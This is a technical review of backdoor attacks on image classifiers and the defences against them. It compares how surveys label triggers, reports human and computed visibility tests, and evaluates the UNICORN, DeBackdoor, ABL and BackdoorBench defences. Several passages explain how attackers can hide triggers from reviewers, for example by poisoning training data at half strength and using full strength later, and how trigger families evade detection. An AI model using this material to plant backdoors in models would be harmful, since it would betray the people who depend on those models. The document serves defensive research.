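Guo and colleagues classify attacks first by the attacker's control of training, because that determines what a defender can examine. Their full-control category leaves out attackers who edit the weights after training, so it would exclude Gu and colleagues' method of multiplying certain weights by 20.

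BackdoorBench's table has the most columns. Its headings come from an earlier survey, evidently the one on adversarial machine learning, which has the same lead author and uses the same categories. But the table omits that survey's distinction between manually designed and learnable triggers. Wu and colleagues therefore give WaNet, LIRA and BppAttack identical rows, even though LIRA learns its trigger and the other two don't. All three are listed as follows: training-controllable, invisible, covering the whole image, non-additive, sample-specific, static and wrongly labelled.

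In their survey, Wu and colleagues divide attacks where the attacker controls training into two groups. In "two-stage" attacks, the attacker first makes the poisoned images and then trains the network. In "one-stage" attacks, the attacker optimises the trigger and the weights together. They put LIRA and Input-Aware in the one-stage group. The name is confusing for LIRA because its own procedure has two stages, but the attacker does learn the trigger and the classifier together in the first stage.

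### How much access does WaNet need?

Abbasi and colleagues discuss WaNet under dataset poisoning, while BackdoorBench and Dunnett and colleagues say it requires the attacker to run the training. Part of this disagreement comes from Abbasi and colleagues' categories, which separate attacks by whether the backdoor enters through the dataset, through later changes to the weights, or while the network is in use. None of these quite fits an attacker who runs the training from the start.

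Input-Aware is similarly hard to classify. Its attacker must train a pattern generator and the classifier together, but Abbasi and colleagues list the attack under both dataset poisoning and injection at inference, the second because the generator makes a new trigger for each test picture. The inference label is misleading because every attack described here needs a triggered picture at test time, and Input-Aware's backdoor is already in the network by then.

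With WaNet, however, there is also a real disagreement about which level of access to classify it by. A survey can use the control of training that Nguyen and Tran assumed when they published the attack, or the least access with which it has worked, which is the ability to supply data. Either choice is reasonable if the survey applies it to every attack.

BackdoorBench and the attack survey also seem to disagree about whether WaNet's trigger is learned. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues write that an attacker who controls training can learn the trigger and the weights jointly, and they list LIRA, Input-Aware, WaNet and BppAttack as examples. Read strictly, this would make WaNet's warp a learned trigger. But Nguyen and Tran draw the warping field at random and never adjust it, and the attack survey calls the field "pre-defined". The list makes sense if it covers attacks in which the attacker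 has enough access to learn a trigger, whether or not they do so.

### When is a trigger additive?

Dunnett and colleagues call LIRA additive, but BackdoorBench calls it non-additive. LIRA's formula, T(x) = x + g(x), supports the additive label, but Dunnett and colleagues define the term loosely. They call a trigger additive if the triggered image equals x + ρ, where x is the clean image and ρ is the trigger pattern. Taken literally, this covers every trigger, because any triggered image equals the clean image plus the difference between the two. Even WaNet's warped row, 100, 150, 200, 200, is the clean row 100, 100, 200, 200 plus 0, 50, 0, 0.

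The definition excludes something only if it limits what ρ may depend on. If ρ must be the same for every picture, SIG is additive, but LIRA isn't, and neither is Blended, whose residual α(t − x) changes with the picture. If ρ may depend on the picture, LIRA, Blended and WaNet all qualify. A more useful test is how the attacker makes the image. A LIRA attacker computes a pattern and adds it, whereas a WaNet attacker moves the sampling points without computing a pattern to add.

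Dunnett and colleagues don't apply this test consistently. They also call BppAttack additive, although it rounds the image's own brightness values, and SSBA, whose encoder returns a complete new image. Their other two categories are replacement, as in BadNets, and warping, which they use only for WaNet, so "additive" seems to cover everything else.

The attack survey has a narrower formula for an additive trigger:

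T(x) = αg₀(x) + (1 − α)g₁(ε),  with α between 0 and 1.

Here ε is the trigger, and g₀ and g₁ are whatever processing the attacker applies to the picture and the trigger before mixing them. Wu and colleagues say elsewhere in the survey that g₁ may also take the clean picture as an input, so LIRA may pass this test even though its noise comes from x and not from a separate trigger.

BackdoorBench's entry for Input-Aware is stronger evidence that its entry for LIRA is a mistake. Like LIRA, Input-Aware computes its pattern from the image, but it overwrites pixels with that pattern, and the table still marks it as additive. It is hard to think of a definition of "additive" that includes overwriting pixels with a generated pattern but excludes adding generated noise, so the LIRA entry is probably an error.

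### When is a trigger sample-specific?

The attack survey defines a trigger as sample-agnostic if the residual is independent of the clean picture, but its equation requires the residual to be the same for every picture. ReFool meets the first condition but not the second, because the attacker draws a new reflection each time and the draw doesn't depend on the picture.

Patched and Blended fail both conditions because their residuals depend on the pixels under the trigger. BackdoorBench's table still marks them as sample-agnostic, which is how nearly everyone describes them, so the error is in the survey's formula.

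Li and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether all triggered images contain the same pattern t, however it changes their pixels. By this test, Patched and Blended are sample-agnostic. The answer for WaNet depends on whether its pattern is the warping field, which is the same for every image, or the resulting pixel changes, which differ between images. Li and colleagues discuss WaNet with the invisible attacks and call Input-Aware the first sample-specific attack, while BackdoorBench marks both attacks as sample-specific.

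*Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which a trigger is fully sample-specific only if it fails on images other than the one it was made for, a property the paper calls exclusiveness. SSBA's triggers for faces would not qualify, since they worked 98.1% of the time on faces they were not made for.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

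Much of the confusion over "static" and "dynamic" triggers comes from two 2020 papers that use "dynamic" differently. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* defines a static trigger as one with a fixed pattern and location, and a dynamic trigger as one whose pattern and location can vary. Its trigger function takes the image, pattern and location as separate inputs, so the attacker can choose the pattern and location without looking at the image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran compute the trigger from the image.

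Later work uses both meanings of "dynamic trigger". Popovic and colleagues equate dynamic triggers with sample-specific ones and give WaNet as their example. The attack survey calls a trigger dynamic if it varies or contains some randomness across the poisoned images, and gives ReFool as an example because the attacker chooses some of its settings at random.

In a third sense, "fixed" can describe a trigger that the attacker chose in advance rather than learned. So a label such as "fixed" or "dynamic" may refer to any of three properties, and a trigger can be fixed in one sense but not in another.

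| Attack | Did the attacker learn the trigger? | Do the changes adapt to the picture's content? | Can the same picture get a different trigger next time? | BackdoorBench | Dunnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | No | No | No | Static | Static |
| Narcissus | Yes | No | No | – | – |
| WaNet | No | Yes | No | Static | Dynamic |
| LIRA | Yes | Yes | No | Static | Dynamic |
| Input-Aware | Yes | Yes | No | Dynamic | Dynamic |
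| ReFool | Only the shortlist | No | Yes | Dynamic | – |

A learned trigger can be the same for every image, as in Narcissus, and a trigger chosen in advance can change each image differently, as in WaNet. Once trained, LIRA's generator always returns the same noise for a given image, while a ReFool attacker can choose a different reflection each time.

The two surveys' labels for WaNet are compatible, since WaNet applies the same warping field to every picture but the resulting pixel changes differ. Dunnett and colleagues say they took their categories from a 2022 benchmark that evaluated nine defences. This was probably the first edition of BackdoorBench, which also had nine. If so, the two labels come from the same source, but the definition changed between them. Dunnett and colleagues first distinguish attacks by whether all poisoned pictures share one trigger, then say that dynamic methods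 make the trigger depend on the picture. ReFool's triggers vary between pictures but don't depend on them, so it is dynamic by the first criterion but not the second. It isn't among the attacks they classify.

Lee and colleagues appear to reverse BackdoorBench's labels for ReFool and WaNet. They sort attacks into fixed-local, fixed-global, fixed-multiple and dynamic, and choose BadNets, Blended, ReFool and WaNet as representatives. If the two lists are in the same order, ReFool is fixed-multiple and WaNet is dynamic. Their definitions support this reading. "Fixed-multiple" means that several triggers lead to one target class, which fits ReFool's set of 200 reflections, and "dynamic" means that the attack makes a trigger for each image.

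Different definitions can't explain every label in BackdoorBench. In the January 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues marked Input-Aware, SSBA, LIRA, WaNet and BppAttack as static. In a later edition, they changed only Input-Aware and SSBA to dynamic. The five should share a label whether "dynamic" means that the trigger changes between uses, which is true of none of them, or that it depends on the picture, which is true of all of them. WaNet might merit a different label from Input-Aware because its warping field is constant, but LIRA, like Input-Aware, uses a trained network to compute a trigger from the picture, so the revision looks unfinished.

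The later edition also added Marksman to its table, which classifies the attack as keeping the correct labels on poisoned images. The survey's text, however, lists Marksman among the attacks that change labels. The table also marks the trigger as sample-agnostic, although Marksman's generator takes the image as an input.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates input-space triggers, which are simple patterns such as a white patch, from feature-space triggers, which come from complex transformations and are hard to see. This newer division has a similar weakness because it combines how the attacker makes a trigger with how visible the trigger is. Input-Aware's triggers, for example, don't fit clearly into either group because they come from generator networks but are visible.

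## What people notice, and what happens when a trigger changes

A trigger's visibility depends on who is looking and how strong the attacker makes it, although BackdoorBench and other surveys label each trigger as either visible or invisible. To test visibility, Nguyen and Tran picked 25 German traffic-sign pictures at random, made a triggered version of each and mixed the two sets together. Forty people learned how the attack worked and what to look for, then said whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack.

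The test covered Patched, Blended, SIG, ReFool and WaNet. Doan and colleagues later ran a similar test for LIRA, again with 25 signs and 40 people.

| Attack | Triggered pictures judged genuine | Clean pictures judged triggered | Errors on all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| ReFool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
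| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| LIRA | 60.8% | 40.0% | 50.4% |

Half the pictures were triggered, so someone who guessed at random would be wrong about 50% of the time. Someone who called every picture genuine would also be wrong half the time, missing every trigger but getting every clean picture right. That person would have a 100% error rate if only missed triggers counted, so errors on clean pictures have to count too.

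Participants took 38.6% of WaNet's warped signs for genuine, which Nguyen and Tran describe as not far from the 50% expected from random selection. The attack looks less impressive when the clean signs are included. Participants suspected 61.4% of the warped signs but only 17.4% of the clean ones, so they could often tell the two apart. With LIRA, they suspected 39.2% of the triggered signs and 40.0% of the clean ones, so they couldn't tell them apart. They took 60.8% of LIRA's triggered signs for genuine, which is above 50% only because they leaned towards answering "genuine".

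A human inspector's usefulness also depends on how often they flag clean pictures by mistake. If 10 of 1,000 pictures carried a warping trigger, an inspector with the participants' error rates would flag about 6 of them and about 172 clean pictures. With SIG's stripes, the inspector would flag all or nearly all of the 10 triggered pictures and about 26 clean ones. With LIRA's trigger, the inspector would flag about 4 triggered pictures and 396 clean ones.

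ReFool caused the most false alarms of the four older attacks, perhaps because people looking for reflections flagged ordinary glare. The patch, a sticker, is the crudest of the four triggers, but people missed it more often than the three that cover the whole picture, presumably because a small object in one place is easier to overlook.

### How far to trust the ranking

The LIRA table leaves out SIG, but its twelve figures for Patched, Blended, ReFool and WaNet match those in the WaNet paper to the decimal place. A new round of answers would be very unlikely to reproduce all twelve, so Doan and colleagues almost certainly copied them. Different people looking at different signs may therefore have judged LIRA, so the gap between 28.0% and 50.4% is only a rough comparison. But LIRA's 50.4% is at chance level whatever the other attacks scored.

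The choice of pictures probably mattered most for WaNet. The warped signs that participants caught most often included a round sign that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved right edge. Traffic signs have regular outlines that make distortion easy to see, so the same warp might be harder to spot on a photograph of a frog.

The pictures were also small, since the networks take these signs as input at 32 by 32 pixels. Nguyen and Tran don't state how large the pictures appeared on the participants' screens, and enlarging them could make a bent edge easier to see.

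Each attack appeared at only one strength, so the table ranks particular settings, not kinds of trigger. People would probably have missed the cartoon far more than 1.4% of the time if it had been blended in at 2%, the strength Chen and colleagues used in training. LIRA's noise is hard to see mainly because its designers capped it at about 1.3 levels out of 255.

Participants judged single pictures without labels, whereas someone reviewing a dataset could also notice wrong labels or the same sticker on many pictures. The test was easier than real inspection in other ways, because participants knew which attack to expect and the set contained both versions of every sign.

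### Measuring visibility without people

Researchers often report a computed distance between the clean and triggered pictures instead. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for ordinary pictures is

10 log₁₀(255² / average squared change per pixel).

A higher PSNR, in decibels, means the two pictures are closer. On the four-pixel row, SIG's residual of 20, 0, −20, 0 has an average square of 200, which gives about 25 decibels. WaNet's residual of 0, 50, 0, 0 has an average square of 625, which gives about 20. By this measure the warp is more conspicuous, but people missed it about fourteen times as often as SIG's trigger. The row exaggerates the difference because a quarter of its pixels lie at an edge, but PSNR does penalise an edge that has moved slightly as if someone had painted over it.

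LPIPS, another common measure, compares the features that a trained network computes from the pictures, and it usually matches human judgement better. Nguyen and Tran report both measures for sample warps, but at 224 by 224 pixels, so the values don't apply directly to the small sign images in their study.

A single measure cannot establish how visible a trigger is. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, report an average PSNR of 24.76 decibels and an LPIPS distance of 0.0335 for their attack, and call the changes visually subtle. That PSNR is about the same as for a SIG wave of strength 20, and far below the minimum of 46 decibels that LIRA's limit guarantees. Lilith's triggers may still be harder to see than SIG's stripes, as the low LPIPS distance suggests, but Feng and colleagues did not test them on people.

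### Weak in training, strong in use

Someone who inspects a training set may not see the trigger at the strength the attacker will use later, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and Barni and colleagues. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied such mismatches systematically in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a separate network at each of several strengths and tested every network at every strength, changing one setting at a time, such as a patch's opacity or width, the height of SIG's wave or the strength s of WaNet's warp.

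The experiments covered seven attacks and four datasets, with 5% of the training pictures poisoned, or 10% for the CelebA faces. The table shows part of the CIFAR-10 results. Even a network that ignored the trigger would show a success rate of about 10%, because the rates include pictures already in the target class.

| Trigger and full strength | Full in training and use | Half in training and use | Half in training, full in use | Full in training, half in use |
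|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch, 100% opacity | 99.98% | 99.88% | 100% | 46.49% |
| Blended cartoon, 30% opacity | 99.89% | 96.89% | 99.99% | 14.42% |
| SIG, wave of strength 20 | 96.52% | 66.28% | 96.51% | 19.77% |
| WaNet, s = 2 | 99.83% | 95.50% | 99.95% | 65.25% |

Weakening the trigger after training made the attack much less successful, but strengthening it did not. With SIG, a network trained on the weaker wave responded to the full wave as reliably as a network trained on the full wave. An attacker could therefore have shown reviewers stripes at only half strength and succeeded just as often.

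The simple filter that detects Blended's pattern on the four-pixel row suggests why. The pattern adds 102 to the filter's reading at 20% opacity and 255 at 50%. A network trained at 50% only has to separate readings near 0 from readings near 255, so it might put its cut-off halfway, at about 127, which a 20% pattern would not reach. A network trained at 20% might put its cut-off at 51, which any stronger pattern would exceed.

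Real networks are more complicated, but measurements by Lin and colleagues fit this account. They recorded the neurons most involved in the backdoor in networks trained with a patch trigger. The stronger the patch at test time, the further those neurons' activity moved from its level on clean images. For a given test patch, activity on patched and clean images was harder to separate in the network trained on the stronger patch.

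A trigger can also be too weak for the network to learn. A cartoon trigger trained at 5% opacity succeeded 46.07% of the time when tested at 5% and 94.12% when tested at 20%. A random-noise trigger, also trained at 5%, never succeeded more than 18% of the time at any opacity. Chen and colleagues had also needed higher opacity for a random pattern than for a cartoon. Weak triggers lowered accuracy on clean images slightly more, though the loss stayed below 2 percentage points.

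The same asymmetry appears with the patch, the blend, the wave and the warp, so it seems to come from how networks learn a trigger rather than from any one type of trigger. How far success falls depends partly on the strengths compared. WaNet kept the most success at half strength, but that strength, s = 1, is still twice the setting that Nguyen and Tran used, while a half-strength cartoon has only 15% opacity. The last column of the table therefore can't show that warps tolerate weakening better than blends.

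The failure at low strength also depends on the training data. When Lin and colleagues trained with a patch at a single opacity, even the best choice of opacity had a success rate of just 10.61% at its worst test opacity. When they used a patch at 70% opacity in half the poisoned images and 10% in the other half, the lowest success rate was 92.77%. In their abstract, they attribute that figure to a mixture of 100% and 10%, but in their detailed results the figure for that mixture is 66.98%.

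They also tried physical triggers on networks trained with digital ones, using stickers of different sizes for the patch and sheets of translucent pink plastic for the blend. The attacks again worked when the physical trigger was stronger than the one in training and failed when it was weaker. Overall, they succeeded less often than with digital pictures.

### When the type of trigger matters

Unlike making a patch more opaque, making it larger moves its parts, which could break the attack on the CelebA faces. These pictures were 128 pixels wide. A network that ignored the trigger would score about 28% on them.

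| Patch width in use, after training at 8 pixels | Flower | Pokémon figure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 99.84% | 99.99% |
| 10 pixels | 99.50% | 99.99% |
| 12 pixels | 37.23% | 99.87% |
| 16 pixels | 28.82% | 99.73% |
| 24 pixels | 29.10% | 99.55% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the flower's failure to how little its large and small versions overlap. A white ring failed in much the same way, while a fan-shaped flower kept working up to 14 pixels. The rule that "stronger is safe" therefore applies to opacity or wave height, but it applies to size only for some shapes. Shrinking harmed both patches in the table, and neither had any effect at 12 pixels after training at 24.

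A warp trigger's success rate can rise and fall as the warp gets stronger. A CelebA network trained with WaNet at s = 0.4 gave a success rate of 98.89% at s = 0.6, 44.39% at s = 1, 85.42% at s = 1.6 and 64.03% at s = 2. Lin and colleagues attribute this to periodic effects in the distortion. One possible source is the blur from resampling, which is strongest at an offset of half a pixel and disappears at one pixel. If the network had partly learned to recognise blur, its response would rise and fall as the warp grew.

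Those experiments didn't vary the trigger's position. On the four-pixel row, moving Blended's pattern one pixel sideways turns 255, 0, 255, 0 into 0, 255, 0, 255. At 20% opacity, this changes the filter's reading from 102 to −102, so the same pattern now counts as evidence against the trigger. A sticker ten pixels wide would still overlap most of its old position after the same move. Fine patterns should therefore be more sensitive to movement than coarse ones, although a real network has many filters and may learn to tolerate shifts that occur in training.

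In 2023, Abad and colleagues varied the trigger's position as well as other settings. They tried three patch sizes, five positions, three colours and four poisoning rates on four kinds of pretrained network, and also included SSBA and WaNet. They repeated each experiment five times, which produced 11,120 backdoored networks. They mainly found that a patch's size affects success more than the poisoning rate does. But they tested each network with the same kind of trigger it was trained on, so the study shows which triggers a network can learn, but not how much a trigger can change after the network has learned it.

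Lin and colleagues did not test LIRA, and they leave optimised triggers to future work. LIRA's noise is so faint that even saving or compressing a picture can weaken it, whereas WaNet's warp still worked when the picture was photographed from a screen.

### Lilith: one trigger in training, others in use

A stronger or larger trigger is still a version of the same pattern. Feng and colleagues asked whether a backdoor learned from one trigger would also respond to a family of other triggers that never appear in the training data. Their attacker only supplies data. In the default setting, the poisoned images are mislabeled, and the attacker designs the triggers on a surrogate model using separate images.

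The attack depends on where the network's internal features place triggered pictures, treating each picture as a point in space. The attacker first looks for a training trigger, called the anchor, whose pictures form a tight cluster well inside the target class. The attacker then makes small changes to the anchor and keeps the new triggers whose pictures land near that cluster.

A short calculation gives the distance that is near enough. Let γ be the lead of the target class's score over its closest rival at the centre of the anchor's cluster. Suppose no score can change by more than L per unit of distance. At a distance d from the centre, the target's score may have fallen by Ld and the rival's risen by Ld, so the target is sure to win as long as 2Ld is less than γ. A new trigger has its own cluster, with its centre at a distance a from the anchor's and nearly all its pictures within a radius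 r. The new trigger therefore works on nearly all pictures if

a + r < γ / 2L.

If γ is 12 and L is 1, the limit is 6. A trigger with a = 3 and r = 2 is safely inside it, but one with a = 5 and r = 2 is outside and might fail.

The attacker can measure these distances only on the surrogate, so the guarantee also assumes that the victim's network arranges the pictures similarly. Feng and colleagues also don't estimate a global value of L in practice. The calculation explains the design, but whether a particular attack works still has to be tested by experiment.

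On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training pictures poisoned, the anchor succeeded 99.5% of the time and the unseen family 97.1% on average. Across five datasets and five network designs, the family's average success was at least 90% even with 0.5% poisoned. The drop in clean accuracy varied, and the largest was 5.3 points, with 5% of the pictures poisoned.

The success rate depended heavily on the choice of trigger family. Random changes to the anchor within the permitted region succeeded 75.0% of the time. Keeping only those whose features stayed close to the anchor's raised this to 93.5%. Changes outside the region succeeded 10.1% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. The backdoor therefore responds to triggers related to the anchor, not to unfamiliar patterns in general. The distances that Feng and colleagues report compare triggered pictures with clean ones, so they don't show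 how different the family's members look from one another.

They also trained networks with other attacks, including ReFool, WaNet, SSBA and Narcissus, and tested each on unseen variants of its trigger. Most of these attacks worked well with their original trigger, but their success rates fell more than Lilith's when the trigger changed. All the variants had to stay within the same limits on transformation and visibility, but Lilith's had also been screened for features close to the anchor's. If the other attacks' variants were not screened this way, part of Lilith's advantage comes from more careful trigger selection rather than from a backdoor that generalises better.

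Lilith's family of triggers kept a high success rate after JPEG compression, resizing, added noise, partial covering and changes in brightness. Their strength is probably part of the reason, since they change the most affected pixel by about 27 levels on average, about twenty times LIRA's limit.

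## How defences fare against each kind of trigger

The attacker's access determines which defences the victim can try, and the trigger affects how well they work. A victim who trains the model can search the training data, change the training procedure and examine the finished network. A buyer of a finished model doesn't see the training data. If the seller offers the model only as an online service, the buyer can't inspect or change its weights either.

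| What the victim has | Defences this makes possible | Attacks that face them |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and control of training | Searching the data, altering the training | Patched, Blended, SIG, ReFool, SSBA, Narcissus, COMBAT, and WaNet if the attacker only supplies data |
| The finished model's files | Pruning, fine-tuning, trigger inversion with access to the weights | All of the above, plus LIRA, Input-Aware and WaNet as published |
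| Only the ability to run the model | Checking incoming pictures, searching for triggers by trial and error | All of them |

Victims in the upper rows can also use the defences in the rows below. An attacker who only supplies data therefore has to get past every kind of defence, while a LIRA attacker avoids those in the top row. In their 2025 review of 183 defence papers, Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model and 33% change how the model is trained. They argue that researchers are neglecting the earlier stages, where defences could be more effective.

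Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) is a defence for victims who control training. A network usually learns to link a trigger to a class sooner than it learns to recognise objects, so the loss on poisoned pictures falls early. ABL sets aside pictures with suspiciously low loss and later trains the network to forget them. Wu and colleagues, who built BackdoorBench, tested ABL on CIFAR-10 against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 pictures that ABL set aside carried the trigger, but at 5% none did, so ABL had no poisoned pictures for the network to forget.

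The loss on poisoned pictures doesn't fall early for every trigger. Wu and colleagues saw a clear early drop with Blended and SIG, but in some BadNets tests the network learned the poisoned pictures more slowly than the clean ones. They suspect that a small patch doesn't survive the random changes made to pictures during training. If so, a small patch could evade this kind of defence more easily than a faint pattern over the whole picture.

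At the other extreme, a buyer has one model, a few clean pictures and no access to the weights, and wants an answer before using the model. Popovic and colleagues compared more than twenty earlier detection methods and found only two, AEVA and B3D, that suit this buyer. Both focus on patches. Neural Cleanse needs the weights to guide its search, and STRIP checks pictures once the model is in use, so neither qualifies.

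### UNICORN: looking for a patch in another representation

In 2023, Wang and colleagues extended Neural Cleanse's search for a patch to triggers such as warps with a method called UNICORN. It first rewrites the picture in another form, applies a patch there, and then converts the result back to pixels:

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

Here φ is the rewriting step and φ⁻¹ reverses it. The mask m and pattern t work as they do in Neural Cleanse, but on the rewritten picture. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's.

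For example, φ could replace a row of four pixels with its first value followed by the three steps between neighbours. The row 100, 100, 200, 200 becomes 100, 0, 100, 0, and the row 200, 200, 100, 100 becomes 200, 0, −100, 0. A trigger that overwrites the third number with 0 removes the edge, so the rows convert back to 100, 100, 100, 100 and 200, 200, 200, 200. The same patch on the rewritten rows therefore lowers the last two pixels by 100 in the first row and raises them by 100 in the second, which no single pattern of pixel changes could do.

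The defender doesn't know which φ suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN trains two neural networks, one to approximate φ and one to reverse it, while it searches for m and t. Two networks with so much freedom could turn any picture into a picture of the target class. Wang and colleagues therefore require that:

- the two networks together nearly restore an unaltered picture;
- the mask covers no more than about a tenth of the rewritten picture;
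- the triggered picture still resembles the original;
- the trigger determines the prediction whatever else the picture shows.

To enforce the last requirement, UNICORN looks for a small part of the network's internal activity that carries the trigger and combines it with the remaining activity from a different picture. If the backdoor is genuine, the output should still be the target class. Wang and colleagues tested this on a network with a patch backdoor, taking the remaining activity from 100 random clean pictures, and the output was still the target class 95.32% of the time. When they dropped the requirement, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers on one type of network fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

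The UNICORN paper compares its method with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each reconstructed trigger worked on new pictures. For three of the triggers, the paper also reports how many of 20 backdoored networks each method detected.

| Trigger | Success of reconstruction: Neural Cleanse | Success of reconstruction: UNICORN | Detected by Neural Cleanse | Detected by UNICORN |
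|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Blended | 90.75% | 99.74% | – | – |
| SIG | 89.69% | 99.17% | – | – |
| Colour filter | 63.63% | 96.54% | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 99.95% | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 99.33% | – | – |

Each method also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. Neural Cleanse handled Blended and SIG nearly as well as the patch, although those two triggers cover the whole picture. It did much worse with filters, warps and reduced brightness levels, whose pixel changes depend on the picture. All six triggers are predefined, so these failures can't be due to the triggers being learned.

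UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse and needs the model's weights. Wang and colleagues did not test it on LIRA.

### DeBackdoor: searching without the weights

Popovic and colleagues' method, DeBackdoor, needs only the model's outputs. The defender lists the broad types of trigger an attacker might use, then searches each type for a trigger that reliably makes the model assign pictures to one class. For example, a patch search varies the patch's position, shape and colours, while a WaNet search tries control grids of three to six points per side, with different random numbers for each grid.

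The attack success rate is a poor guide for this search because it changes only when a prediction flips. Suppose a candidate trigger gives the target class a probability of 0.40 and its closest rival 0.50, and a small adjustment changes these to 0.45 and 0.48. The success rate on that picture is zero both times, although the second trigger is better. Popovic and colleagues therefore average a smoother score over the clean pictures:

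1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here δ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability among the other classes, and λ sets how sharply the score changes around δ = 0. With λ = 10, the adjustment raises the score from 27% to 43%.

The search, called simulated annealing, starts with a random trigger and makes small random changes to it. It keeps every improvement, but it also accepts some changes for the worse, many early on and fewer later, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger. With 32 clean pictures and 10,000 steps, checking one class took about a minute or less on one graphics card.

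Popovic and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. DeBackdoor reached 1 for Blended on all four datasets. For patches, it got 0.9 on MNIST and 1 on the other three. For WaNet and LIRA, it reached 1 on all three datasets tested, for both all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. The next table gives the average score of the best trigger DeBackdoor found in clean and backdoored models.

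| Attack | CIFAR-10: clean → backdoored | German traffic signs: clean → backdoored | MNIST: clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, all-to-one | 28.8% → 99.9% | 46.9% → 99.8% | 48.1% → 99.9% |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 28.8% → 97.8% | 46.9% → 99.7% | 48.1% → 99.5% |
| LIRA, all-to-one | 15.8% → 75.0% | 10.2% → 93.4% | 16.0% → 98.6% |
| LIRA, all-to-all | 15.8% → 67.8% | 10.2% → 59.3% | 16.0% → 97.5% |

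The perfect scores mean that some cut-off separates clean models from backdoored ones, but a buyer has to choose it in advance. Popovic and colleagues use 95% for WaNet. The same cut-off would miss at least some of the LIRA models on CIFAR-10, since their average was 75.0%.

The published formula also can't produce these numbers with the recommended λ of 0.6. δ is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and the score can't rise above 65%. The experiments may have used the network's raw scores, which have no such limit, instead of probabilities.

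DeBackdoor's results for WaNet depend on knowing the attack, because the search uses WaNet's formula and its usual grid sizes. Popovic and colleagues compare the method to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a description of it. DeBackdoor can still detect some new attacks that closely resemble old ones. For example, its patch search detected c-BaN, which uses a generator network to produce many different patches.

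### One backdoor, several triggers

Popovic and colleagues detected LIRA by searching for one faint noise pattern that worked on every picture, rather than trying to reconstruct LIRA's generator. They found such a pattern in the backdoored models and call it a by-product of the attack. LIRA's training had made the network respond to a constant pattern as well as to noise made for each picture.

That makes it more puzzling that Neural Cleanse failed to detect LIRA in Doan and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Neural Cleanse accepts only patches that flip more than 99% of pictures. If the constant noise works on roughly three quarters of CIFAR-10 pictures, as its average score suggests, Neural Cleanse would have to enlarge its patch to flip the rest, and the patch might then be too large to be flagged.

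UNICORN's reconstructions also differ from the attackers' triggers in many cases. Wang and colleagues explain that backdoors are imprecise, so similar triggers can also activate them. They found that backdoors with patch triggers are more precise than those with warps or filters. Imprecision helps a defender who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor, since any working trigger is evidence of one.

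A defender who blocks the attacker's exact trigger could leave others that still work, such as LIRA's constant noise. Retraining the network to ignore a reconstructed trigger can fail in the same way, as it did when Huang and colleagues tried it on WaNet.

Finding a working trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. Some of the MNIST models had patches as large as 10 by 10 pixels, on images 28 pixels wide. A search allowed to use patches this large can redraw the digit, and it found successful triggers in clean models too. When DeBackdoor named the wrong target class for a backdoored MNIST model, it always named "8", presumably because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

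### BackdoorBench: which triggers are hardest to remove?

A victim who detects a backdoor may still want to use the model. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences that try to produce a safe model. They used four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. This gave 11,492 results, about three quarters of the possible combinations. Their written analysis discusses Patched, Blended, SIG and WaNet but gives no results for ReFool or LIRA, although the software includes both.

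They score each defence by how much it lowers the attack's success rate, minus any loss of clean accuracy:

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 94% to 90% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

With a poisoning rate of 5% and one network design, most defences scored well against the BadNets patch and poorly against Blended on all four datasets. Each attack uses one predefined pattern on every image, so Blended's resistance cannot come from learning the trigger or adapting it to the picture. However, a low score does not always mean that a backdoor is hard to remove, because the attack may have rarely worked before the defence was applied, leaving little for the defence to reduce.

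Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three datasets with smaller pictures or fewer classes.

Raising the poisoning rate can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the defence. Against defences that try to filter out the poisoned pictures, the success rate usually rose with the poisoning rate, probably because the filter missed more of them. Against fine-tuning and related repairs, it rose at first and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues investigated this with Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Before the repair, the backdoored model correctly classified 99% of the clean pictures used for fine-tuning at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at 10%. They suggest that fine-tuning changes the weights more when the model has more mistakes to correct, and so damages the backdoor more.

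That example may not apply to other attacks. On CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack with a poisoning rate of 10% puts the trigger on every picture in the target class. Turner and colleagues had found that this makes the network misclassify clean pictures of that class, which could account for most of the lost accuracy. A dirty-label attack at the same rate would leave many clean examples of every class.

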